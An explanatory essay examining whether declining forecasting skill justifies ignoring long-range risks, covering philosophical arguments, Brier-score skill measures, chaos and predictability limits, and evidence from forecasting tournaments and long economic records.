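# Does the Limit of Forecasting Skill Justify Ignoring Long-Range Risks?

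## The argument for ignoring what cannot be forecast, and the terms it uses

Forecasts of most things become less accurate further into the future. Meteorologists predict tomorrow's weather better than next month's. The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Many decisions have consequences at horizons where forecasters have little skill. An engineer sizing a sea wall, a government choosing where to bury nuclear waste and a foundation funding work to prevent nuclear war all have to act on events that may be decades away or may never happen. A *long-range risk* is a possible harm ten or more years ahead.

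Some people conclude that nobody needs to take such risks into account. Spelled out, their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasting skill, meaning accuracy beyond what a simple benchmark would achieve, falls as the horizon grows.
2. Past some horizon there is no skill left.
3. Without skill, nobody has a usable probability for the event.
4. A risk without a usable probability deserves no weight in a decision.
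5. So people may ignore risks that lie past that horizon.

Line 5 follows from the four premises, but the premises are different kinds of claims. Premises 1 and 2 are about how forecasters perform, and a long enough record could settle them. Premise 3 is about what it takes to have a probability at all, and premise 4 is about how to decide. When someone shortens the argument to "nobody can predict that, so why worry about it?", it is easy to miss that a person could have excellent evidence for premises 1 and 2 and none for 3 and 4.

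### Who has argued this way

The full argument is hard to find in print, though pieces of it are common. G. E. Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, asked how anyone could know that one action would turn out better than another. He reasoned that the effects of an action continue without end, while our knowledge of causes covers only a short stretch of them. In section 93 he wrote that no one who meant to be rational would be guided by "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most", and that people generally think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good within a few years, months or days.

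In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) quotes that passage as a concise statement of the main objection to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mostly on how our actions affect the very distant future. Tarsney adds that this was not Moore's purpose, and the rest of section 93 supports him, although the passage on its own seems to justify ignoring all later effects. Moore goes on to say that our ignorance of the far future does not justify choosing the greater good within the period we can foresee. We would also need a positive reason to think that later effects will not reverse the balance of the earlier ones. He calls this a "large postulate" and defends it only tentatively, on the grounds that an action's effects seem to spread and thin out with time, until in most cases the choice makes no difference a hundred years later.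 If nobody can show this, he concludes, nobody has rational grounds for calling any action even probably right.

So Moore rejects premise 4, although his sentence about "a few centuries" sounds much like the argument. He claims instead that the effects of actions fade. This is plausible for most of what a person does in a day, but much less so for an action that causes or prevents something permanent, such as the extinction of a species.

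A century later, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner made the claim about horizons again, this time with data. Tetlock had spent about two decades scoring experts' political forecasts in a project called Expert Political Judgment. In *Superforecasting* (2015), they wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting geopolitics or economics ten years out, "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" and the occasional lucky hit. They attributed the limit to how small disturbances grow in complex systems, and added that in Tetlock's research experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

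Accuracy that falls toward chance can still be above it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found a smaller gap between the shorter and longer forecasts than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. Tarsney suggests that Tetlock drew too pessimistic a conclusion from his own data, in which accuracy stayed significantly above chance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, write that Tetlock's original project did not show forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile and had no data bearing directly on the question.

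The same paper describes two camps. "Radical Skeptics" expect long-range forecasting to become hopeless quickly, while "Moderate Meliorists" expect some topics to stay predictable for much longer than others. It also cites writers, among them James Gleick and Deirdre McCloskey, as having concluded that long-range forecasting is impossible. That is an extreme view of premises 1 and 2, but it leaves premise 4 open, because someone who holds it can still have reason to insure a house.

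Popular writing comes closer to making the whole argument. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that no one is good at predicting the longer-term or even medium-term results of a radical new technology. He says nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring, and he expects nobody to do better with artificial intelligence. He recommends "radical agnosticism" to people who see a high risk that AI will destroy humanity. On this view, every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is a distant possibility like all the others, and he would go ahead with the technology.

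The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is moving from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it'll be fine". Alexander was unsure exactly what Cowen's argument was, so he considered several versions. In one, disaster is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has about a 1% chance. But splitting the harmless outcomes more finely lengthens the list without making disaster any less likely. In another version, anything that nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander's counterexample is the early response to the new coronavirus, when, by his account, doctors found no studies on whether it spread between people and told everyone to relax because there was "no evidence" that it did.

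These objections seriously weaken premise 4, but they leave out part of Cowen's position. He also argues that the long period of stability is ending with or without AI, so the choice should not be framed as one between risk and safety. He supports technical work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. That would be odd if he gave the risk no weight at all.

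### Dismissal, a smaller weight, or a different plan

Cowen's position shows that we can respond to a risk we cannot forecast without ignoring it. Suppose the planners of a coastal town accept that nobody can say whether a great flood will come in the 2060s. They could leave floods out of their plans for that decade, which is *dismissal*, the response line 5 recommends. They could instead give the flood less weight than they would if they had good evidence about it. Or they could give it as much weight as before but prepare differently, by buying out the lowest-lying houses, which helps whenever a flood comes, instead of building a barrier designed around one predicted storm.

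Giving a risk less weight and giving it no weight can lead to very different decisions when the stakes are high. An ordinary expected-value sum multiplies each outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives counts as ten lives lost, while ignoring the risk counts it as zero.

People who distrust long-range forecasts often recommend a different way of planning. The think tank CNAS (2017) cites the advice of Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, to plan on the assumption that predictions will fail. It also describes organizations that have given up explicit prediction in favor of the ability to react fast. Neither approach assumes that surprises do not matter.

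In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend a claim very close to premise 3 for one kind of event, human extinction caused by AI. They argue that there are only a few ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. A forecaster can use a *reference class*, a group of past cases from which to take a rate, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. A forecaster can also use a reliable theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but no such theory exists for extinction by AI. The remaining option is personal judgment backed by a track record, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", but they reject restrictions on AI development.

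A measure that only reduces the risk will always fail that last condition, because it has costs and, if the risk is negligible, almost no benefits. For such measures, the rule has the same result as dismissal. Whether this is a fault depends on premise 4, which the essay does not try to defend in general.

Schwitzgebel defends outright dismissal, but over a much longer span. His paper *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* holds that nobody can be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead, and that expectations about effects so remote should not influence our decisions even slightly. He is friendly to planning for the next several hundred years. His reasons also differ from those in the numbered argument. He accepts that we can foresee some things about the world in a billion years, such as that the Sun will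 probably still be there, but denies that we can foresee what difference our own actions will make by then. Tarsney distinguishes two forms of this doubt about our influence: people may lack the power to improve the far future, or they may have it but be unable to tell which actions would do so.

### What "no skill" means

Premise 2 turns on a technical word. A *probability forecast* attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as 0.2 for "this government will fall within a year". One such forecast is hard to fault, because an event with a chance of 0.2 sometimes happens. A large set of them is another matter, and the usual measure for it is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap over all *N* questions:

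Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The score splits into three parts. Sort the questions into groups that received the same stated probability, and let the *base rate* be the share of all the questions that came true. Then

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

*Calibration error* is the squared gap between the probability stated for a group of forecasts and the share of that group that came true, averaged across groups weighted by size. *Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so a forecaster cannot change it. *Resolution* is the squared gap between each group's share of true outcomes and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. It is large when a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

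For example, a forecaster might give 20% to 50 questions and 0% to another 50. Ten of the 100 events happen, all in the first group. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the first group happened and none of the second did, so the calibration term is 0. Uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each group's share is 0.1 away from the base rate of 0.1, so resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. The Brier score is 0 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. Averaging the squared gaps between forecast and outcome gives the same score, because ten gaps of 0.64 and forty of 0.04 add up to 8, and 8 divided by 100 is 0.08.

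*Skill* compares this score with that of a benchmark, here someone who knows only the base rate and says 10% every time:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ benchmark's Brier score)

The benchmark scores 0.09, so the forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.08/0.09, or about 11%. Other ways of answering the same 100 questions come out like this:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
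|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on the first 50, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 10% on all | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 40% on the first 50, 0% on the rest | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −11% |
| 50% on all | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | −178% |

The forecaster who says 40% has negative skill but still has useful information about which half of the questions to worry about. This forecaster exaggerates, and anyone who noticed could correct for it. The forecaster who says 10% throughout cannot tell the questions apart at all but is perfectly calibrated, and the base rate is the right forecast for someone with no resolution. "No skill" can describe either a forecaster who has no information beyond the base rate or one who has some and misuses it.

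The benchmark also matters. In Muehlhauser's account, Tetlock could compare his experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", which gives every possible answer the same chance, so 50% each when there are two answers and a third each when there are three. The chimp is the bottom row of the table, and forecasting 10% for every question scores much better. Accuracy close to chance is therefore a different finding from accuracy close to the base rate, and the difference is very large on questions about rare events.

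Tetlock reported calibration and resolution separately (he calls resolution "discrimination"). As Muehlhauser explains, a calibration score of 0.01 means the stated probabilities missed the observed frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and a score of 0.04 means they missed by about 20. A discrimination score of 0.01 means the experts accounted for about 6% of the variation in outcomes. In the worked example, the same score corresponds to 11% of the variation, because outcomes vary less when events are rare.

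That makes skill hard to measure on exactly the events that long-range planners care about. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousand-fold. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel and something like a hundred thousand forecasts might be enough, which is still far too many for catastrophes. The *skill horizon*, the point at which skill can no longer be distinguished from zero, therefore depends partly on how many questions someone has scored, and a failure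 to find skill may only mean that nobody could measure it.

The next three sections, on why skill decays, on forecasting tournaments and on forecasts made ten or more years ahead, test premises 1 and 2. The two after those, on what probability remains and on base rates, test premise 3. Premise 4 comes up in the section on cut-off dates and discount rates and in the one on vague or tiny probabilities. The sections on predicting what an action will change and on waiting for later forecasts cover whether the limits of foresight should affect what people do about a distant risk, even if those limits don't justify ignoring it.

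## Why forecasting skill decays and how its limit is measured

According to premises 1 and 2, forecasting skill falls as the horizon grows and eventually reaches zero. How fast it falls, and whether it ever reaches zero, depend on what people are forecasting. Some quantities keep returning to an average, others wander without returning to one, and in chaotic systems small errors in the starting data grow until they make the forecast useless.

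### Quantities that return to an average

Suppose a lake stands a meter above its usual level. Next year it will probably still be high, though less so, and in ten years this year's level will hardly matter. Statisticians describe this with a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

next year's level = μ + φ × (this year's level − μ) + a random shock

Here μ is the long-run average and φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one year's level and the next. The best forecast for *h* years ahead multiplies today's gap from the average by φ^*h*. With φ = 0.8, the forecast is 80 centimeters above average next year, 33 in five years and 11 in ten. The share of the lake's variation that such forecasts explain is

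share explained = φ^(2*h*)

which comes to 64% at one year, 11% at five and 1% at ten. This share is also the forecaster's skill, if the score is the squared error and the benchmark is someone who always forecasts the average.

Forecasting skill shrinks toward zero without quite reaching it. A typical error is 60% of the lake's ordinary variation at one year, 94% at five and 99% at ten, and it levels off at 100%. Someone deciding how high to build a dock still knows roughly how far the lake rises and falls, even if they can't predict its level in a particular year.

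### Random walks

In a random walk, each year's value is last year's value plus a shock, and nothing pulls it back. The best forecast at every horizon is today's value. The shocks pile up but partly cancel, so the spread of the errors grows with the square root of the horizon:

spread after *h* years = spread of one year's change × √*h*

If an interest rate typically moves by one percentage point a year and has no fixed average to return to, the spread of plausible values keeps widening, to about 3 points after ten years, 5 after 25 and 7 after 50.

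Skill is also harder to define for a series that wanders. Its past average is a poor benchmark, because the series may have moved away from it long ago, and almost any forecast that starts from today's value will beat it. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) point out that predictability measured this way approaches 100% as the record gets longer, however good or bad the forecasts are. They test forecasts of changes in the series instead.

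### Chaos

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes, even without random shocks. While errors are small they grow exponentially, at some rate λ:

error after *t* days = starting error × e^(λ*t*)

A forecast stops being useful once the error reaches the largest size its user can accept. The ecologists Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, give the resulting horizon as

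horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the horizon only a little. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, so measurements ten times as precise extend the horizon by 6.6 days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by 20 days. Even these gains depend on the model being otherwise perfect. Petchey and colleagues simulated a chaotic animal population and found that a forecaster with a poor estimate of its growth rate gained nothing from a more exact count of the starting population. When they added random births and deaths, the horizon became very short however good the other data were.

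Under this formula, good enough instruments could in principle extend forecasts to any horizon. But the atmosphere may have a finite limit, because errors in its smallest features grow fastest and then spread to larger ones, so a smaller starting error also grows faster. Suppose that halving the error once added two days to the forecast, halving it again added one more day, then half a day, and so on. No amount of halving would extend the forecast by more than four days. Geophysicists and mathematicians, including Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this finite limit the "real" butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

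### Estimating a skill horizon

To estimate a skill horizon, researchers choose a score, a benchmark and a tolerance, which is the smallest amount of skill that still counts. They then score past forecasts at each horizon to find where skill drops below the tolerance. In *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, the economist Galbraith (1999) measured skill as *forecast content*, with the mean squared error as the score and the average as the benchmark. The *content horizon* is the point beyond which content is zero or less. The lake's content never falls to zero, so its horizon depends on the tolerance. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, use tolerances of 10%, 5% and 2%, which would give the lake a horizon of five, six or eight years respectively.

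Breitung and Knüppel turned the idea into a statistical test. They checked whether forecasts one quarter ahead correlated with outcomes more strongly than chance would explain, then repeated the check for two quarters and so on, stopping at the first horizon where the correlation could be due to chance. They applied the test to forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area, which the firm Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters. On average across countries, GDP growth forecasts were informative for only about two quarters ahead.

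Forecasts of some other economic variables stay useful for much longer. In US and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004, Galbraith and Tkacz found that GDP growth was hard to forecast beyond the shortest horizon, while inflation forecasts still had some content at 36 months, the longest horizon they tried for monthly data. They warn that this result may overstate how far ahead inflation can be forecast, because a shift in average inflation during those years would make inflation look slower to return to its average than it really was.

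The horizon can change with the definition of growth. Breitung and Knüppel report that Galbraith and Tkacz found little content beyond one quarter in forecasts of growth from one quarter to the next, but a horizon of about four quarters for growth over a whole year. This is partly because next quarter's year-on-year figure includes three quarters that have already happened.

In ecology, too, how far ahead a forecast can reach depends on what is being forecast. Petchey and colleagues simulated a community of competing species and forecast both the abundance of one species and the total mass of all of them. When the species could evolve, the total stayed predictable for longer than the single species' abundance, possibly because one species' losses were another's gains. A forecaster may therefore be able to estimate roughly how much fish there will be in 20 years without knowing which species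 will be common.

Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) add in *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* that people use "forecast horizon" for three different measurements. A *potential* horizon comes from running a model several times from slightly different starting points and seeing when the runs diverge. It shows how far ahead the model could forecast if it were a perfect copy of the world. An *actual* horizon comes from comparing forecasts with observations and seeing when the error exceeds what the user can tolerate. A temperature forecast that is off by two degrees may be fine for most people but useless to a farmer worried about frost. A *relative* horizon, the kind premise 2 is about, is the point where the forecasts stop beating a benchmark.

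### Daily weather and climate averages

Galbraith and Tkacz imagine asking a weather forecaster for the temperature on a date one year from now. The forecaster would normally give the historical average for that date. This forecast has a great deal of skill relative to the average over all days of the year, because it reflects the difference between January and July, but it has no skill relative to the historical average for the date, because the two are identical.

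The average temperature of a future decade depends much less on today's winds than on sunlight, the oceans and greenhouse gases, so errors in measuring today's winds do not ruin a forecast of it. Our inability to predict daily weather a month ahead is therefore no reason to doubt a climate forecast for 2060, though that forecast could be wrong for many other reasons.

### Testing the two-week weather limit

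Researchers disagree about the limit for daily weather. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More detailed models have since raised the estimate to about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

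Vonich and Hakim tried to beat these figures with GraphCast, Google's machine-learned weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used an algorithm to adjust the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, and they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. For 61 of the dates, the researchers matched up to 32 days of weather. The correlation between those forecasts and the observed departures from normal stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for practical usefulness, for 27.5 days and was still statistically significant at 33 days.

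These were forecasts of the past, and the algorithm used the later weather to find the right starting point. The logarithm in the chaos formula shows how hard it would be to find that point without the later weather. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so they grow about a billionfold in 30 days. A real-time forecaster would need a starting state accurate enough to withstand that growth, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no method for finding one.

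The adjustments may have corrected GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the weather data. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the gap comes from differences in the inputs the models accept, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that part of the improvement is specific to GraphCast. In the *Science* news article *30 day forecast*, Voosen (2025) reports a similar caution from experts that the adjusted conditions may not be the true state of the atmosphere.

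Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason for care, which is that machine-learned weather models lack the real butterfly effect, apparently because their training data leave out small, fast features. The researchers tested this explanation on a simplified system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Neural networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, and their errors grew slowly. Networks trained on everything reproduced the rapid error growth of the real equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather follows the same pattern. The version with 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps has faster error growth and is useful for only 2.0 days.

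So slow error growth inside such a model is weak evidence about how errors grow in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim can reply that GraphCast's forecasts matched a record of real weather for a month, which would have been very unlikely if large weather systems were unpredictable after two weeks. They suspect that small-scale errors affect the large scale only weakly, and they may be right. But matching a month of weather after the fact is much easier than forecasting it. The experiment weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit, but it does not yet provide a way to make 30-day forecasts.

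### Long-run economic records

Few data sets are long enough to test forecasts over decades. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series of about 150 years each, covering ten variables such as growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, they forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. Each forecast was a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. The table shows how often it did for the median series.

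| Model | Type of variable | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | Returns to an average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Random walk | Returns to an average | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| AR(1) | Wanders | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Random walk | Wanders | 70% | 72% | 78% |

When the model suited the variable, the ranges were about as reliable as they should have been at 10 years and tolerably reliable at 25. Otherwise they were far too wide or far too narrow. Lunsford and West consider no model well calibrated at 50 years, because the results varied so much between series. For the middle half of the series in the top row, the share of outcomes inside the range ran from 28% to 80%.

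This tests calibration, which can persist at horizons where skill has disappeared. For variables that return to an average, the AR(1) model's single best guesses were no more accurate than the past average at any of the three horizons. By the usual benchmark, the model had little or no skill even at ten years, but its ranges were still reasonable at 25 years. This counts against premise 3, which says that nobody has a usable probability without skill.

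### When a small sample hides skill

With few forecasts, an estimated skill horizon tends to come out too short, as Breitung and Knüppel show with simulated data. In one simulation they used an AR(1) process modeled on US GDP growth, with a correlation of 0.42 from one quarter to the next. Today's value carries some information about every later quarter, so there is no true horizon to find. They then counted how often their correlation test detected this information:

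| Quarters ahead | Variation explained in theory | Detected with 50 forecasts | Detected with 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 88% | 99% |
| 2 | 3% | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 6% | 6% |

The test allows false alarms about 5% of the time, so at three quarters it does no better than it would if there were nothing to detect. A single run on 50 forecasts would most likely show a horizon of one quarter. Missing the information at two quarters matters little, because it was too faint to be useful. The simulated forecaster had to estimate the process from limited data, and its forecasts had slightly larger errors than the plain average. But the test also usually failed on a process with a true horizon of exactly two quarters, finding the right answer in 11% of runs with 50 forecasts and 21% with 100.

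Sample size affects the 33-day weather result in the same way. Vonich and Hakim count the 61 forecasts as about 52 independent ones, so a correlation has to exceed 0.32 to be significant at the 1% level. With 500 independent forecasts, a correlation of about 0.10 would be enough, so the measured horizon could be longer even if the model and the atmosphere stayed the same.

Weather forecasters can collect 500 cases in a few years, but there are hardly any cases for forecasts over decades. Even the long records used by Lunsford and West allow at most ten separate 10-year forecasts per series, four 25-year ones and two 50-year ones. Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because the same wars and depressions hit many of them at once. With two independent trials, a useless method and a good one can easily get the same score.

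## Accuracy in forecasting tournaments over months and years

Forecasts over decades are scarce, but researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of forecasts over months and years. Many come from *forecasting tournaments*, in which people give probabilities for the same questions about elections, wars, economies and new technologies, and the organizers score them afterwards. Nobody has a reliable equation for how errors grow in these fields, so scored forecasts are the main way to find out how fast skill declines.

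### Expert Political Judgment

The claim that experts' accuracy falls toward chance within five years comes from Tetlock's first project. Founders Pledge's *Professor Philip Tetlock's forecasting research* recounts that Tetlock ran a series of tournaments with hundreds of experts between 1984 and 2003. Each expert answered questions on about 17 topics for each of four countries, two inside their specialty and two outside it, which let him compare specialists with well-informed outsiders. A typical question asked for the probability of each of three possible futures, such as the governing party losing, keeping or strengthening its majority.

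The forecasts looked one to 25 years ahead, but when Tetlock published his results in a 2005 book, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock told Muehlhauser that the book's "short-term" forecasts look one or two years ahead and its "long-term" ones usually three to five. The averages below come from the notes to Muehlhauser's review, published by Open Philanthropy. The last column uses Tetlock's conversion from resolution to the share of variation explained.

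| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 | 13% |

Random guessing would have a resolution of zero. The experts' resolution fell by about a fifth between the shorter and the longer horizon but stayed well above zero. The non-experts' resolution fell by less than a tenth, and their calibration improved.

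The base rate is a harder benchmark. Under the Brier score formula, a forecaster beats someone who knows only the base rate when resolution is larger than calibration error. The experts narrowly beat the base rate on short-term questions, with resolution of 0.027 and calibration error of 0.023, but narrowly lost to it on long-term ones, with resolution of 0.021 and calibration error of 0.026. At three to five years, they could still tell more likely events from less likely ones, but their probabilities were miscalibrated enough to cancel the benefit.

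Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, points to a chart in Tetlock's book where extrapolating each country's recent trend was more accurate than every group of human forecasters, and formal statistical models were more accurate still. Some political and economic outcomes were therefore more predictable than the experts' scores suggest.

### The Good Judgment Project

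In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament between five teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Most questions were about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

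Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, kept their status from one year to the next, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes them as staying highly accurate for two years across hundreds of questions. Some people in any top 2% get there by luck, and their scores should drop the following year. Since most superforecasters continued to do well, most of the difference between them and other forecasters was probably due to skill.

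*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. As information came in, the forecasters' accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. They were overconfident by only about 3%, and by 1% if they had received an hour of training and worked in teams. This is evidence against premise 3 for forecasts made months ahead, because the forecasters were less accurate at longer horizons but mostly lowered their confidence to match, so their probabilities did not become much less trustworthy.

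The best evidence on how accuracy changed with the horizon is a chart in the project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA. Muehlhauser reproduces it in a footnote. The chart uses AUC, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Like resolution, AUC does not measure calibration.

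About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance on this measure, while superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right. Muehlhauser thinks the results are at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer horizons, though nobody can tell from this tournament.

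Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* reports a similar result: over all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Kokotajlo also quotes a seminar in which Tetlock said that superforecasters looking 400 days ahead were roughly as accurate as regular people looking about 80 days ahead. On these questions, then, superforecasters were at least roughly as accurate as regular forecasters when looking three to five times as far ahead. Anyone who had tested only the regular forecasters might have concluded that skill at forecasting geopolitics runs out after a year.

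### Why distant questions can look easier

Ordinary volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were close to chance at one year, while Tetlock's earlier experts still had some resolution at three to five years. These results are not directly comparable, because the two projects used different measures and asked different kinds of questions. According to a superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed, the organizers of the IARPA tournament chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, which would exclude the easy questions that almost anyone can answer well. Tetlock's earlier questions covered a standard list of topics for each country, including some that rarely change, such as national borders.

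The choice of questions can even make accuracy appear to improve with distance. In a 2021 analysis for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, Charles Dillon collected 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where anyone can post a prediction and anyone can judge whether it came true. The scores got better at longer horizons:

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated | Gap |
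|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The fourth column is the score these users would have expected if all their stated probabilities had been right. It falls when people give answers closer to 0% or 100%. The fall in this column accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the actual scores. PredictionBook users seem to have made a larger share of their long-range predictions about things that were easy to be confident about, and probably didn't foresee distant events better than near ones.

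Moderators at Metaculus, another forecasting site, require a clear rule for deciding each question. The site's forecasts are less accurate at longer horizons. Dillon scored the community's combined forecast on 798 yes-or-no questions and found a Brier score of 0.151 for horizons under a year and 0.169 for the group with the longest horizons.

Open Philanthropy found no clear difference in accuracy between its staff's shorter-range and longer-range predictions. Staff attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that a charity will reach a milestone by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 that had come due. Their average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. About half covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. Staff usually scored their own predictions, which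 may have made the predictions seem more accurate than they were.

Prieto suggests that the three patterns differ because of who chooses the questions. People who choose their own questions, such as PredictionBook users and grantmakers, may avoid long-range ones that look hopeless. When an outside body sets the questions, as IARPA did, near and distant ones are more likely to be otherwise equally hard, and accuracy drops with distance. Metaculus is in between because its users write most of the questions but then open them to everyone. Prieto acknowledges that this is a guess made after seeing the data, but it fits all of these results.

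A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a site has questions about close elections, where the answer is yes half the time, and about coups, where it is yes 5% of the time. Its users have some skill one year ahead but none five years ahead, when they can only give the base rate for each kind of event. Most one-year questions are about elections, and most five-year questions are about coups.

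| Horizon | Brier score, elections | Brier score, coups | Mix of questions | Pooled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 | 0.040 | 80% elections, 20% coups | 0.168 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 20% elections, 80% coups | 0.088 |

The pooled score is almost twice as good at five years, even though the forecasts no longer have any skill. Scoring each kind of question against its own base rate corrects this and shows skill falling from 20% to zero on elections and from 16% to zero on coups. If the distant questions were mostly about elections, the pooled scores would instead exaggerate how fast skill declines.

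Dillon's data also show that, on both sites, events happened less often than users predicted. This bias grew with the horizon, and better matching of questions would not remove it. Dillon fitted a straight-line correction to half of the PredictionBook forecasts by users who had made at least 25. Under that correction, a forecast of 50% corresponded to a probability of about 45% for events less than a year away and about 32% for events more than five years away. Dillon advises treating these rough figures with caution.

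This may happen because forecasters neglect base rates. Most PredictionBook questions are about whether a particular event will happen, and people may hesitate to give a plausible event a low probability when it has years to occur. People using such forecasts to judge a distant risk therefore have a reason to lower the stated probability, but not to dismiss the forecasts as uninformative, because a bias in a known direction can be corrected.

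### Following one question over time

Another way to deal with differences in difficulty is to compare forecasts of the same event made on different dates. Suppose a forecaster gives an election result a 60% chance a year ahead and an 80% chance a month ahead, and that result then occurs. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, and the choice of question cannot explain the drop.

Dillon thinks the PredictionBook results are probably a case of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses the trend within each one. Forecasts on a given question get worse the further ahead they are made, but the long-range questions are easier, so the pooled scores get better. Dillon built on an earlier analysis of the two sites, which found evidence of this.

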